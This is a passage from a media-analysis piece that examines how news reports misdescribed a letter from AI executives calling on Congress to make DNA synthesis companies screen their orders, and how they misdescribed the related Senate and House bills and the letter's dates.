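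Some articles described the legislation incorrectly. Williams wrote that the Senate bill, S. 3741, would make companies keep records for future investigations. The signers had asked for that, but the bill doesn't explicitly require it. He seems to have confused the request with the bill. The Deep Dive calls S. 3741 a "companion measure" to H.R. 3029, the House bill. A companion is normally the same or nearly the same bill in the other chamber, and these two differ on the main point, since only the Senate bill would require companies to screen. *Fortune* dates the introduction of S. 3741 to February 2026, but the Senate referred it to a committee on January 29. Senator Tom Cotton's office publicized it in February.

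Reports also differ on the letter's date. GEN says it was published late in the evening of June 3. TechNews says the companies made their appeal on June 4, which is consistent with GEN because late evening in Washington is already the next day in Taiwan. FAI also dated its own page June 4. Yellow says the executives signed on June 5, which can't be right because Wormuth had published her statement about signing by then. Brooks's comment that the letter was "published today" could also mislead readers, since the Berkman Klein Center's notice is dated June 8.

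### What readers of the headlines would have got wrong

The headlines correctly reported that leading AI executives were worried about biological weapons and had said so together. But most people who read only the headlines would have misunderstood what the executives wanted. "Laws Against AI Biothreats" and "AI safety gaps" sound like a call for rules on AI, and even The Verge's more careful "tougher protections against AI-aided bioweapons" could easily mean filters on chatbots.

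This is the most serious misunderstanding because it changes who would have to obey the law. Readers could have given Altman, Amodei and the others credit for inviting Congress to regulate their own companies, when the letter asked it to regulate DNA companies. Those readers would also have had no cause to wonder whether the executives were trying to deflect limits on AI, which is the best reason to be skeptical of them. That may be partly why no prominent critic seems to have made the charge.

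People who read only the headlines, especially those in *Fortune* or SlashGear, would also have thought the signers considered the danger more immediate than they did. They would not have learned that companies selling DNA supported the law. A member of Congress deciding how to vote would find that fact more useful than the news that two AI executives had stopped arguing.

Lack of space doesn't fully explain these problems, since Yellow fitted the request into a 13-word headline, fewer words than *Fortune* used. Not everyone in Washington misread the letter. Senator Ossoff's message to the White House science office named the AI companies, as the headlines had, but also covered the trade in synthetic nucleic acids.
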